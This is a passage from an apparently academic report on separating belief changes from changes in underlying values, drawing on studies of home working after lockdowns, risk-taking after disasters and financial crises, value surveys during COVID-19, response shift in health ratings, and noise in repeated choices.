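| Equipment, skill and technology | US survey answers, and more Australian searches for monitors and office chairs during lockdowns | how well home working serves existing values |
| Less stigma | US survey answers | beliefs about what others will think |
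| Employers' decisions | more empty offices, more formal home-working agreements and more job advertisements offering home working in the long-lockdown states | which options workers have |
| Moving house | in 2022–23, movers in those states settled 37.7 km farther from the city centre than movers elsewhere | the cost of going to the office |
| Worries about infection and crowds | US and Australian survey answers | beliefs about risk, and possibly terminal values |
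| Time at home being worth more | suggested by Ketter and colleagues but not measured | terminal values |

Employers' decisions look especially important. By early 2023, nearly a quarter of new office-job advertisements in the long-lockdown states offered home working, compared with about 15 percent elsewhere. At the end of 2024, a gap of 6 to 8 percentage points remained after adjusting for differences in occupation and industry. Moving house can also make a temporary change hard to reverse. A worker may buy a house far from the city because she expects to work at home, and then keep working at home because the commute is now so long, even if she values being at home no more than she did in 2019.

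The answers about crowds come closest to suggesting an intrinsic preference change. Workers in the long-lockdown states reported more discomfort in crowds in 2022 and 2023, but the survey hadn't asked about this before the pandemic, so nobody knows whether the gap was new. The discomfort could also reflect a belief that crowds spread disease. Discomfort in crowds probably explains little of the rise in home working, since the main results barely changed when Ketter and colleagues controlled for anxiety about COVID and other health measures.

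In *Measuring the Productivity of Working from Home*, Braun, Cyronek and Rupert (2022) used a model to try to separate the effects of tastes and productivity. They studied 47,792 American time diaries from 2003 to 2019, when average hours worked at home rose from two to four a week. They estimated that an hour worked at home rose from 27 to 39 percent of the productivity of an hour at the workplace. When they held preferences at their 2003 level, the model still produced most of the increase in hours worked at home.

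This suggests that home working can double without much change in taste, but the period studied ends before the lockdowns. The result also depends on how the model separates productivity from preferences, since productivity varies by occupation and preferences vary by demographic group. If programmers of every age and background had come to enjoy being at home, much of the change would probably have appeared in the model as higher productivity.

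The method that worked with the Underground map is hard to apply to home working. People in occupations where home working was already common before 2020 presumably knew more about it, so learning should have changed their behaviour least. Ketter and colleagues found that more of the home working tended to last in these occupations. That isn't good evidence against learning, because the work in these occupations is also more practical to do at home. The Underground comparison avoided this problem because the map's distortion is separate from the quality of the train service.

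### What would have shown a change in values

For the strike, the most useful data would come from commuters who had little to learn because they already used both routes regularly. Travel records from the previous year could identify them. If many of them switched after the strike, mainly to quieter but slower routes, a new dislike of crowds would become a serious explanation. It would be stronger if the same people also began avoiding crowded lines on weekend trips in parts of London the strike hadn't affected. Asking them before and after the strike to choose between trips with guaranteed times and crowding would measure any change in preference directly. Telling switchers that their new route had become slower, as in the reversal test, would also help, but card records alone don't show what people believe.

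The best people to study for a change in how much they value home working itself are those who already worked at home part of the week in 2019, with good equipment and an employer who let them choose. Suppose researchers had offered them the same two jobs in 2019 and 2023, differing only in location, with pay, hours, commute, workload, promotion prospects and infection risk all specified. A worker who would have given up 2 percent of her pay to work at home in 2019 and 8 percent in 2023 would probably have come to value being at home more. General surveys of personal values during the pandemic can't replace this comparison, because someone can report that family matters more to her without valuing home working any more than before.

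## Risk-taking after disasters and financial crises

After a flood or a market crash, many people take fewer risks. They may now think bad outcomes are more likely, or they may mind bad outcomes more than before. In Savage's theory, the shape of a person's utility function u represents her attitude to risk, so the change in beliefs is instrumental and the change in how much she minds bad outcomes is intrinsic. Economists have tried to separate the two by offering people lotteries with stated odds, so that their beliefs about the odds don't affect their choices, just as a guaranteed travel time removes the commuter's beliefs about the bus from her choice.

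### A lottery with stated odds

Suppose a ticket gives a 50 percent chance of winning 100,000 yen, about $1,000, and otherwise pays nothing. It is worth 50,000 yen on average. Someone who would pay at most 10,000 yen for it is giving up a good deal of expected money to avoid the risk, and the less she would pay, the more risk-averse she is. Her highest price λ satisfies

u(W) = ½ × u(W − λ) + ½ × u(W − λ + 100,000)

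where W is everything else she owns. If an interviewer asks her again after a disaster and she now offers 6,000 yen, a new belief about the ticket can't be the reason, because the odds and the prize are the same. Selling her shares would be much harder to interpret, since she might have done that because she expects lower returns.

However, the stated odds fix only one part of the formula. A disaster may have reduced W or made her less sure what W will be next year.

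### Risks outside the lottery

A hypothetical farmer owns goods worth 100 days' wages, and his utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth. He can accept a bet on a single fair coin toss, which would win him 40 days' wages or lose him 25. A flood would destroy goods of his worth 60 days' wages, whether or not he had accepted the bet.

| | Utility if he declines | Expected utility if he accepts | Gain from accepting |
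|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 4.605 | 4.630 | 0.024 |
| Flood | 3.689 | 3.545 | −0.144 |

If he thinks a flood has probability q, accepting the bet is worth 0.024 × (1 − q) − 0.144 × q, so he accepts as long as q is below about one in seven. He takes the bet at 12 percent and turns it down at 43 percent. In both cases his utility function is the same and he knows that the coin is fair. Economists call the flood a background risk because he faces it whether or not he takes the bet. If he changes his mind because his estimate of q has changed, the revision is instrumental, even though an interviewer who sees only his answers about coin tosses would record a rise in risk aversion.

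The second row also shows the effect of lost wealth. A farmer with 40 days' wages left after a flood declines the same bet, again without any change in u.

*Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters* (Cameron and Shah, 2013) reviews theories in which background risk makes people more cautious and others in which it makes them less so. Christian Gollier and John Pratt worked out which utility functions lead people to avoid other risks when they face a new one, and called such people "risk vulnerable". The farmer is one of them. But someone who already faces many dangers may hardly notice one more small risk, and in some theories that depart from expected utility, a background risk makes people less averse to other risks.

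### Floods and earthquakes in Indonesia

In October 2008, Cameron and Shah had about 1,550 people in 120 villages in East Java choose one of six gambles for real money. The experimenter hid a blue marble in one hand and a yellow one in the other, and the player picked a hand to determine the payout. The safest gamble paid 10,000 rupiah either way, roughly a day's wage. Average winnings rose with the risk, up to 20,000 rupiah for the two riskiest gambles, which 17 percent of players chose.

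People whose village had suffered a flood or an earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points, or 41 percent, less likely to choose one of those two options. This estimate adjusts for age, sex, education and the village's longer history of disasters, but it depends on roughly a dozen villages, because only about a tenth had been hit. Disasters in 2005, when the damage was worst, had the largest effect, at 16 points, and those between 2000 and 2004 had no clear effect.

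About a year after the games, Cameron and Shah asked the same people how likely a flood was in the next twelve months. Those who had been through a flood put the chance at 42.6 percent on average, and the others put it at 12 percent. The historical rate was about 3 percent. The farmer refused his bet at 42.6 percent and accepted it at 12 percent, and Cameron and Shah likewise conclude that people became more cautious because they perceived more background risk.

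Cameron and Shah did not test whether the difference in choices disappears among people with the same beliefs. Their belief survey came too late for that, since its answers also reflected disasters that happened after the games. They accept that underlying attitudes to risk may also have changed.

The earthquake results fit the two researchers' explanation poorly. People who had experienced an earthquake put the chance of another at 18.2 percent, against 16.8 percent for the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant. If beliefs about frequency explained the choices, earthquakes should have had much less effect than floods. But when the researchers analysed the disasters separately in an earlier version of their work, risky choices fell by 10 points after an earthquake and 6 after a flood. Beliefs about severity might explain some of this, because people who remembered a bad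 earthquake expected the next one to be worse.

The size of the stakes also matters. If the farmer's coin toss could win him only 4 days' wages or lose him 2.5, he would accept it however likely he thought a flood was. The gambles in East Java paid between one and four days' wages. Fear of a flood should barely have affected the choices of someone who weighed these prizes against everything she owned, so the background-risk explanation is more plausible if players compared the prizes with their daily income or the little cash they had on hand.

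Lost wealth looks like a smaller factor. In a separate national survey with hypothetical lotteries, people who had been through more disasters were again more cautious, although losses averaged only about 3 percent of household assets. The result held after adjusting for prior wealth, losses and aid received. Money sent home by relatives elsewhere, which serves as informal insurance, offset only about 16 percent of the effect of a disaster for a household receiving the average amount. Fear is harder to rule out, because a villager who is still frightened might both overestimate the danger and avoid gambles. Her beliefs would then change along with her choices without causing them.

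### The same people before and after an earthquake

*Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) uses a measure of people's risk attitudes from before a disaster, which Cameron and Shah did not have. A national survey asked Japanese households about the 100,000-yen ticket in January and February 2011, a few weeks before the Great East Japan Earthquake of 11 March, and again a year later. The researchers followed 3,221 people in 226 municipalities and compared changes in their answers with how strongly the ground had shaken where they lived. They measured the shaking on the Japanese intensity scale, on which an increase of two points means about ten times the ground acceleration.

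Across the whole sample, the strength of the shaking had no systematic effect on risk aversion, and a pattern appears only when men and women are analyzed separately. Above an intensity of about four, men became more willing to take risks as the shaking got stronger. Women, if anything, became slightly more cautious where the shaking was strongest, but small changes in the analysis could make that result disappear.

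The researchers scored each person at 1 − λ/50,000, where λ is the price in yen that the person offered. Before the earthquake, the average score was 0.738 for men, or about 13,100 yen, and 0.868 for women, or about 6,600 yen. Between intensities of four and six, the men's score falls by 0.06, so their price rises by about 3,000 yen. Much of that difference comes from men at intensity four, who on the same estimates offered about 1,800 yen less than men who had felt nothing. Men at intensity six offered about 1,200 yen more than men who had felt nothing. Only men above an intensity of roughly 5.3 had become more risk-tolerant in absolute terms.

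The stated odds were the same in both years, so a new belief about the ticket can't explain the change. Hanaoka and colleagues did not control for beliefs about other dangers, but a greater sense of danger would make a risk-vulnerable man pay less for the ticket. Losing wealth would normally also make him pay less. Adjusting for income, assets, home ownership and local property prices made little difference to the result, and few people in the sample were likely to have received enough compensation to make them take more risks.

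Emotion remains a possible explanation. Men in the places with the strongest shaking reported more stress, depression and poor sleep, which the researchers note matches the pattern in the men's lottery answers. They found no clear change in women's distress, but a direct test could not distinguish the change in men's distress from the change in women's. The distress results are therefore weak evidence about why only the men's risk-taking changed. The men also became more likely to gamble at least once a week. The evidence that they drank more was weaker, and there was no evidence that they smoked more.

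In the published 2018 version, Hanaoka and colleagues report that the effect on men was almost as large five years later. A passing mood would be unlikely to last that long, though chronic stress might. Of the disaster studies here, this one gives the better evidence that people's attitude to risk itself changed. But the question was hypothetical, the overall result was null, and the survey covered hardly any of the coastal towns the tsunami struck and none of the municipalities directly affected by the nuclear accident.

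### Why the directions differ

Disaster victims became more cautious in Indonesia, while male victims in Japan became more willing to take risks. Other research is also divided. Hanaoka and colleagues cite a study in Thailand that found more caution after a disaster, and studies of Hurricane Katrina evacuees and of civil conflict in Burundi that found less caution.

Study design may be one reason the findings differ. When Hanaoka and colleagues repeated their analysis using only answers from after the earthquake, they no longer found that men had become more risk tolerant. Before the earthquake, risk-averse people had tended to live where the government forecast a lower chance of a severe earthquake, so comparing places only afterwards mixes existing differences with new ones. Cameron and Shah's comparison could have the same problem. They found no sign that disasters affected people's decisions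 to move, and the whole region they studied is at risk. Both facts lessen the concern, but neither establishes how risk-averse the villagers were beforehand.

The samples also differ. The Indonesian players all came from households with children, and women were over-represented among them. In the Japanese sample, women showed no increase in risk tolerance. With a larger share of men, the East Java sample might have shown a smaller fall in risk-taking, but Cameron and Shah don't test this in their published estimates.

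The disasters may also have taught people different things. A village that has flooded once is likely to flood again, and villagers who had seen a flood did expect another. It is less obvious what a once-in-centuries earthquake implies about the risk next year. People also respond to disaster with different emotions. Cameron and Shah cite experiments in which fearful people made more cautious choices, while the researchers who studied the Katrina evacuees attributed their boldness to their emotional state soon after the storm. Since emotion can be used to explain either more or less risk-taking, it is a poor explanation unless someone measures which emotion people felt.

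### Poor returns and pessimism

Financial losses raise the same problem in a form that a standard formula makes easy to see. In the economist Robert Merton's model of investment, the share of wealth a person should hold in stocks is

share = m / (g × v)

where m is how much more she expects stocks to return than a safe asset, v is the variance of stock returns, and g is her risk aversion. If she expects an extra 6 percent a year, v is 0.04 and g is 3, she puts half her money in stocks. If a crash lowers her expectation to 4 percent, the share drops to a third. It also drops to a third if her expectation stays at 6 percent and g rises to 4.5. Her portfolio alone cannot tell an observer which happened.

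In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to study people who had lived through poor stock market returns, such as the generation that experienced the Great Depression. People who had experienced worse returns over their lives were less likely to own stocks and said they were less willing to take financial risks. Those who did own stocks held a smaller share of their liquid assets in them.

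Malmendier and Nagel also looked at investors' expectations to find out how much of this is pessimism. People with worse experiences were more pessimistic about future stock returns. This means m in Merton's formula differs between the groups, so at least some of the difference in their portfolios can be instrumental. People who had experienced poor bond returns were also less likely to own bonds. Beliefs about each asset explain that more naturally than a general dislike of risk, which should not depend so much on which asset had done badly.

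It remains possible that g differs too. The stated unwillingness to take risks is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017) used a question modelled on one from the Survey of Consumer Finances, the survey behind Malmendier and Nagel's results. People choose between combinations such as high return with high risk and low return with no risk. Guiso and colleagues warn that answers also depend on people's beliefs about the stock market. An investor who doubts that risky assets pay well may choose the safe option without being more averse to risk.

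Malmendier and Nagel's findings therefore don't establish that a difference in risk aversion remains once beliefs are held constant. Lower wealth could also contribute, and people born decades apart differ in other ways besides the returns they have lived through. The evidence is compatible with an intrinsic difference, but most of it can be explained without one.

### The 2008 crisis and a frightening film

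An Italian bank interviewed its clients in 2007, before the crash, and in June 2009 Guiso and colleagues had the same company ask them the main questions again. Of 1,541 clients, 666 took part. Those who declined had similar risk attitudes in 2007 and held similar portfolios before and after the crisis, so selective refusal probably doesn't explain the results.

Besides asking about return and risk, the interviewers gave clients a hypothetical choice between a known sum and an even chance of winning 10,000 euros or nothing. A client's risk premium is the gamble's average value, 5,000 euros, minus the smallest known sum she would accept instead. The premium rose from 1,000 euros in 2007 to 2,500 in 2009, which means that the smallest acceptable sum fell from 4,000 euros to 2,500. The share of clients who wanted no financial risk at all rose from 16 to 43 percent. Clients whose risk aversion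 had risen were four times as likely as the others to sell their stocks at the worst point of the crisis.

The two-door question states its odds, so pessimism about the stock market should not affect it directly. Risk aversion rose on this measure as well, which is better evidence of a real change in attitude than the portfolios are. Guiso and colleagues then considered four explanations:

- Lost wealth may explain part of the rise, since clients with exceptionally large losses had larger increases. But risk aversion also rose substantially among clients who had lost nothing.
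- Worse income prospects, a form of background risk, should have mattered less to pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were fairly secure. Their risk aversion rose at least as much as other people's.
- Expectations about stock returns did change among clients who answered that question in both years. More clients refused to answer it in 2009, so the comparison leaves out some people whose beliefs may have changed most.
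- Fear could have made clients less willing to accept any risk, including one unconnected with the market.

Guiso and colleagues tested whether fear alone could have such an effect by showing students a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. Their risk premium was then $672, or 27 percent, higher than that of students who had not seen it. The whole difference came from students who disliked horror films. None of the other three explanations fits, because the scene gives no information about a lottery and doesn't change the students' savings or job prospects. The researchers describe the effect as very similar to the one among the bank's clients, though the clients' risk premium rose by 1,500 euros, more than twice as much.

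The experiment shows that fear can raise measured risk aversion, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show fear did so in Italy. It also complicates the idea that stating the odds isolates terminal values. Five minutes of film is very unlikely to have given the students new values for life. Like the thirsty rats that worked harder for a drink, they were in a temporary state that changed what they would choose. Guiso and colleagues leave open whether fear changes the shape of the utility function or makes the worst outcome more salient. In the second case, the students were attending to a different part of the same problem, as the commuter did when she started noticing how roomy the bus was.

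If the fear fades and people return to their old choices, there was no lasting change in their intrinsic preferences. The Italian survey has only one interview after the crash, so it can't show whether this happened.

Martin Weber and colleagues found no change in risk attitudes during the same crisis. They repeatedly asked online customers of a broker in England to divide £100,000 between a safe asset and the British stock market. Between September 2008 and March 2009 the customers moved towards the safe asset, but their answers to questions about risk attitude did not change. The customers also expected lower returns and more risk, so their move looks like an instrumental preference change. Guiso and colleagues object that the first interviews took place after the crisis had begun, when attitudes may already have shifted. An earlier shift could reconcile the two results, but further changes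 in attitude would still explain little of the customers' move towards the safe asset after September.

### Asking people for their probabilities

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices by assuming something about what they believe, so an error in that assumption also affects the estimate of preferences. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that it would be better to ask people for their expectations as numerical probabilities, which researchers can use to check the assumption or do without it.

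An analyst who assumed that the Indonesian villagers knew the true flood risk would put the chance of a flood at 3 percent for everyone. At that probability, the farmer with logarithmic utility would accept the coin toss, so if he refused it, the analyst would have to conclude that he had become more risk-averse. But if the analyst learns that the farmer thinks a flood is 43 percent likely, his old utility function explains the refusal. Similarly, if an investor reports that she now expects only 4 percent, an observer can use that figure as m in Merton's formula and calculate g from her portfolio, provided the observer also knows her estimate of the variance.

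Numerical probabilities are more precise than words. Two people who both call a flood "likely" may mean 30 percent and 80 percent, and only the higher figure may be enough to explain their caution. But people don't always have a probability ready, as the refusals in the Italian survey suggest. The interviewer also needs people's beliefs, from around the time of the choice, about the lottery, the background risks, and both the likelihood and severity of a disaster.

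Glenn Harrison and colleagues measured both risk preferences and beliefs in *Subjective Beliefs and Economic Preferences During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). In an online experiment in the United States in 2020, they paid people based on their choices between lotteries and the accuracy of their beliefs about the pandemic. Beliefs about the eventual number of deaths changed dramatically between May and November. Risk premiums also differed significantly from those measured before the pandemic, which the researchers consider consistent with an increase in background risk.

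Measuring both at once is clearly better than asking about floods a year after the gambles. But a national death toll is only loosely connected with the dangers a particular person faces. Someone can predict the toll accurately and still be quite wrong about her own chance of falling ill or losing her job. An analyst would have to hold her beliefs about these personal risks constant before attributing any remaining change in her risk-taking to a change in her terminal values.

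## What people report about their values before and after

When researchers ask an investor what return she expects, they learn about her beliefs. Psychologists also ask people what they value, and several long-running surveys happened to question the same people before and after a disruption. Suppose the commuter had rated comfort as unimportant in January and as very important in March, after the strike. Whether that change is direct evidence for explanation B depends on what she took the question to mean and on how much her rating would have changed over those two months without a strike.

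### What value surveys measure

Most recent studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which fall into four groups. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition. Openness to change covers self-direction, stimulation (excitement and novelty) and usually hedonism (pleasure). Self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is care for people one is close to, and universalism, which extends that care to everyone and to nature.

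People who fill in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of what matters to various people and mark on a six-point scale how much each person is like them, instead of rating these labels directly. Some people give high marks to everything, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her scores. The result measures how important a value is to her compared with her other values, so her scores can't all rise together.

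An older survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach lists 18 "terminal" values, which are states a person might want to reach, such as freedom, wisdom or a comfortable life. It also lists 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest, polite or ambitious. This distinction differs from the one in this report between terminal values and derived preferences. Someone who values honesty for its own sake has it as a terminal value in that sense, although Rokeach lists it as instrumental. Someone else may want social recognition, which is on Rokeach's terminal list, only because it brings in customers.

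Researchers often ignore the boundary between the lists. The LISS panel, a large Dutch survey, has used Rokeach's items since 2008, and *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* builds Schwartz's values out of them. For example, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) measures achievement with "a sense of accomplishment" from one list and "intellectual" from the other.

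Neither survey asks people why something matters to them, so a rating doesn't show whether the value is fundamental in Strohmaier and Messerli's sense.

### Ratings during the pandemic

*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports on a sample of Australians whom the researchers had been following for three years when COVID-19 arrived. The team surveyed 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 in November and December. Average values had been stable before the pandemic, but then most of them changed. The table combines the article's results with the researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

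| Group of values | April 2020 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | more important | still more important |
| Openness to change | less important | recovered, except for pleasure and enjoyment |
| Self-transcendence | no clear change | less important |
| Self-enhancement | no clear change | no clear change |

The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic. Daniel and colleagues think worry can change what people value. But worried people presumably also thought they were in more danger, and they may have rated safety higher for that reason. The woman in de Font-Reaulx's flu-shot example values a precaution more when it reduces her risk more. If she rates the importance of protecting herself by how much she would gain from it, her rating will go up in an epidemic even though she minds being ill no more than before.

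Conservation values stayed high in late 2020, although the virus had spread little in Australia. This is some evidence against the idea that the ratings simply followed the danger. It doesn't rule it out, because people can expect danger that hasn't reached them yet, and Australia had not begun vaccinating.

Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, questioned 215 adults nine months before the first Polish lockdown, then two and four weeks into it. They used a version of the questionnaire with 19 narrower values. Ten of these rose by a statistically significant amount and one, hedonism, fell. The rise in security was no longer significant by the fourth week.

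| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Before | Two weeks in | Four weeks in | Change after two weeks, minus the change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in thought | 4.84 | 5.02 | 5.05 | +0.11 |
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 | +0.04 |
| Hedonism | 4.21 | 4.09 | 4.04 | −0.19 |
| Average of all 19 values | 4.34 | 4.41 | 4.39 | 0 |

The bottom row and the last column are calculated from the published averages. They suggest that most of the early rise in security was part of a general rise in ratings. People may have cared more about nearly everything for a few weeks, or they may have become more willing to give high ratings. The fall in hedonism is harder to explain this way because it went against the general rise. It may still partly reflect circumstances, since concerts and restaurants were closed and people might reasonably have felt less like someone who seeks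 out fun.

The opposite happened in Slovenia. In *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, Potocan and Nedelko (2023) found that 85 business students rated all four groups of values lower during lockdown, and that the ratings moved back towards their old levels afterwards. The four groups can't all have become less important relative to one another, so at least part of this change reflects the students' general mood or how they used the scale.

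Studies also disagree about particular values. Self-direction in thought rose in Poland, while openness to change as a whole fell in Australia. *Value changes during war* compares the answers of 600 young Jewish Israelis from a few weeks before October 2023 and eight months later, during the war in Gaza, and reports that achievement and self-direction in action became less important to them. In Russia, *Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Korsunava, 2025) used four waves of a panel between 2020 and 2022 and found that changes were short-lived and values generally stable. Ratings do seem to change often during a crisis, but there is less evidence that the changes last, and the Australian data cover only about eight months of the pandemic.

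### After the 2008 financial crisis

*Changes in Young Europeans’ Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period, using seven rounds of the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2014, with 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries. Each round questioned different people, so the results describe successive groups of young Europeans and can't show that any individual changed.

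Benevolence rose the most after the crisis, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Tradition rose by 0.08 standard deviations and security by 0.06, while self-direction fell by 0.10, hedonism by 0.08 and stimulation by 0.06. In countries with low welfare spending, power, achievement and conformity rose sharply and then fell back. The increases in benevolence, tradition and security seem to have lasted.

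The directions of these changes are better established than their sizes. The main statistical model has a term for each survey round after the first, in 2002, and a crisis term that marks the last three rounds. The crisis term equals the sum of the terms for those three rounds, so their effects can't be estimated separately, and the estimates may only compare one late round with 2002. Sortheix and colleagues partly guard against this by interpreting only results that also hold in a second model, which treats the rounds differently.

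Their results changed little when they adjusted for unemployment and for how well people felt they were living on their income. They attribute the changes in values to a widespread sense of insecurity. But a sense of insecurity includes beliefs about the future, and someone who expects to need her family's help has a reason to put her family first even if she doesn't love them more than before.

Sortheix and colleagues also suggest that people play down values they have little chance of realising, because this spares them frustration. A young man who can't afford to travel might really stop caring about excitement. That would be an intrinsic revision caused by a belief, like the one that followed the letter in Strohmaier and Messerli's example. Or he might only stop thinking about excitement until he has money. His rating would fall in both cases, and a later survey would help tell them apart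 only if his circumstances had improved by then.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, did follow the same people, 1,599 of them, through the LISS panel from 2008 to 2020. For each value they calculated how well people's order, from those who cared about it most to those who cared least, was preserved between one wave and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same and 0 that it was lost. Across the nine values they measured, the average was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and between 0.52 and 0.55 for every later pair of waves. By this measure, the start of the financial crisis was no more unsettling than other periods. (If everyone had moved by the same amount, however, the correlation wouldn't have registered it.)

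The gaps between waves ranged from one to three years, yet the correlation was about the same for the longest gaps as for the shortest. If people's values had been drifting steadily, the correlation should have been lower after three years than after one. Much of the movement between any two waves is therefore probably noise in the answers. Values probably also changed more slowly over time, since the correlation over the full 12 years was lower, at 0.44.

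Shorter studies point the same way. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, earlier research found an average correlation of 0.75 between value ratings six weeks apart, and 0.56 after one to two years. With a correlation of 0.75, and equally spread ratings on both occasions, the change in a person's rating has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.75)) ≈ 0.71

times the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. That is nearly three times the largest average shift after the financial crisis. If one person's rating of benevolence rises by half a standard deviation after a disruption, this is therefore very weak evidence that anything happened to her values. Noise of this kind mostly cancels out in an average over a thousand people, which is why a survey can detect a change in a population that nobody could detect in one of its members. It doesn't cancel out if the disruption makes everyone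 use the scale differently.

### When the scale changes along with the patient

Medical researchers have studied that possibility for decades, because seriously ill patients sometimes rate their quality of life as highly as they did before they fell ill. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, call this kind of effect response shift. (This is Carolyn Schwartz, and the value theory is Shalom Schwartz's.) They distinguish three changes that can alter a patient's rating even if the thing she is rating has stayed the same:

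- Recalibration is a change in her internal standards. Pain she called a 7 out of 10 before an operation may be a 4 to her once she has felt something much worse.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts. Friends may come to matter more to her overall quality of life, and fitness less.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to her. "Good health" may once have meant having no illness and now mean getting through the day without help.

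Reprioritisation comes closest to an intrinsic revision, but it can also be instrumental. A man who can no longer hike may say that friends matter more to him because they now provide most of the pleasure he used to get from hiking. He values pleasure as he always did and has found another way to get it.

Researchers often look for recalibration with a "then-test", in which they ask the patient afterwards to rate her earlier condition again. Suppose she rated her tiredness 5 out of 10 before chemotherapy and 5 after it, but looking back she now gives her earlier tiredness a 2. Then

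after − before = (after − then) + (then − before)

5 − 5 = (5 − 2) + (2 − 5)

The first bracket measures how much more tired she has become by her present standards, and the second measures how far those standards have moved. Someone who compared only the two original ratings would conclude that the treatment had not tired her.

The method works only if she remembers how tired she was. If she doesn't, she may reason that chemotherapy makes people tired, so she must have felt better before, and answer 2 even if her standards had never changed. The same problem would affect a commuter asked in March how much she had minded crowds in January. If she now thinks of herself as someone who avoids the rush hour, she may assume that she always was, or she may exaggerate how much she has changed.

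Frans Oort's method does without memory. In *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005), he treats a patient's score on each of several scales as the product of an underlying condition that nobody observes directly:

score = intercept + loading × condition + error

The loading is how strongly the condition affects that scale. Oort interprets a change in an intercept as recalibration, a change in the size of a loading as reprioritisation, and a change in which scales reflect the condition at all as reconceptualisation. Suppose three scales, for walking, working and pain, have equal loadings. After an operation, the scores for walking and working fall by 10 points and the score for pain by only 2. The simplest explanation is that the patients' physical health has worsened and they have become less ready to call something painful.

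Oort, Visser and Sprangers (2005) applied this to 170 newly diagnosed cancer patients, who answered a standard health questionnaire before surgery and three months later. They found signs of response shift on five of the questionnaire's eight scales. Three scales, including the one for pain, showed recalibration, one showed reprioritisation and one showed reconceptualisation. Each shift had only a small effect on the scores, but correcting for the recalibrations changed the estimated decline in physical health from medium to large.

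This method has its own identification problem. It could detect recalibration of the pain scale only because the other two scales behaved as expected. If patients had recalibrated all three in step, the scores would have looked the same as after a real change in health, much as a change in all of someone's utilities in one state can look like a change in her probabilities. Another limitation is that the loadings measure how strongly differences in health between patients show up in their scores, which is only loosely related to what any one patient cares about.

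Asking the commuter to choose between guaranteed trips avoids most of this problem. If she used to accept 10 extra minutes for the quieter trip and now accepts 16, a change in what she means by "very important" can't explain the difference, because the trade is measured in minutes.

### How often answers change with no disruption

People's choices aren't perfectly stable either, even though they don't depend on a rating scale. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart on average. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions,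 132 of whom finished all five.

Six of the pairs came back in every session, twice each. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people would not recognise them. Their first measure, response stability, is

times she chose her usual patient / times she saw the pair

where her usual patient is the one she chose at least half the time. Someone who saw a pair ten times and picked the same patient in eight of them scores 0.8. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less steady when the features were evenly divided.

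These figures understate how often a simple before-and-after comparison would go wrong, because either of the two answers can be the unusual one. If a person departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers will differ with probability

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

At 6 percent, it is about 0.11. So if researchers had asked one such question before a strike and again after it, between a tenth and a third of people like these would have appeared to change their preference, even though their beliefs and values had stayed the same.

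This makes it harder to measure w from the commuter's choices between trips X and Y. The questions that reveal w most precisely are the ones where she is nearly indifferent, and the kidney study suggests that people also answer those least consistently. Repeating the questions reduces the error. If she departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, taking the majority of five answers before the strike and five after lowers the chance of a false change from 32 to about 11 percent. Comparing groups also helps, because random departures send roughly as many people from X to Y as from Y to X. A large net movement in one direction is therefore better evidence than the total number who switched. Larcom and colleagues accounted for baseline switching in another way, by subtracting the switching among commuters the strike hadn't affected.

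The second measure, model stability, concerns the whole pattern of a person's choices. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to her 60 answers and used it to predict her choice in 10,000 random pairs. They then compared the predictions from two sessions:

model stability = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a participant's two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, her model stability is 0.7. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty inconsistent answers are not many for estimating the weights of eight features, so the models would differ somewhat between sessions even for a person who never changed. The decline over time is better evidence than these differences alone that some people started deciding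 differently.

The people with the steadiest answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they thought about a question they had never faced. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell which, even over several sessions.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to commuting. Few people have a settled view on who should get a kidney, but the commuter has taken the train hundreds of times, so her answers may be steadier. But most of the people who started the kidney study did not give valid answers in three sessions, and those who did may have been more careful than average. To get a baseline for another kind of choice, a researcher would have to ask the same question at least twice, either of people before the disruption or of similar people who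 escaped it.

### What self-reports add to choices

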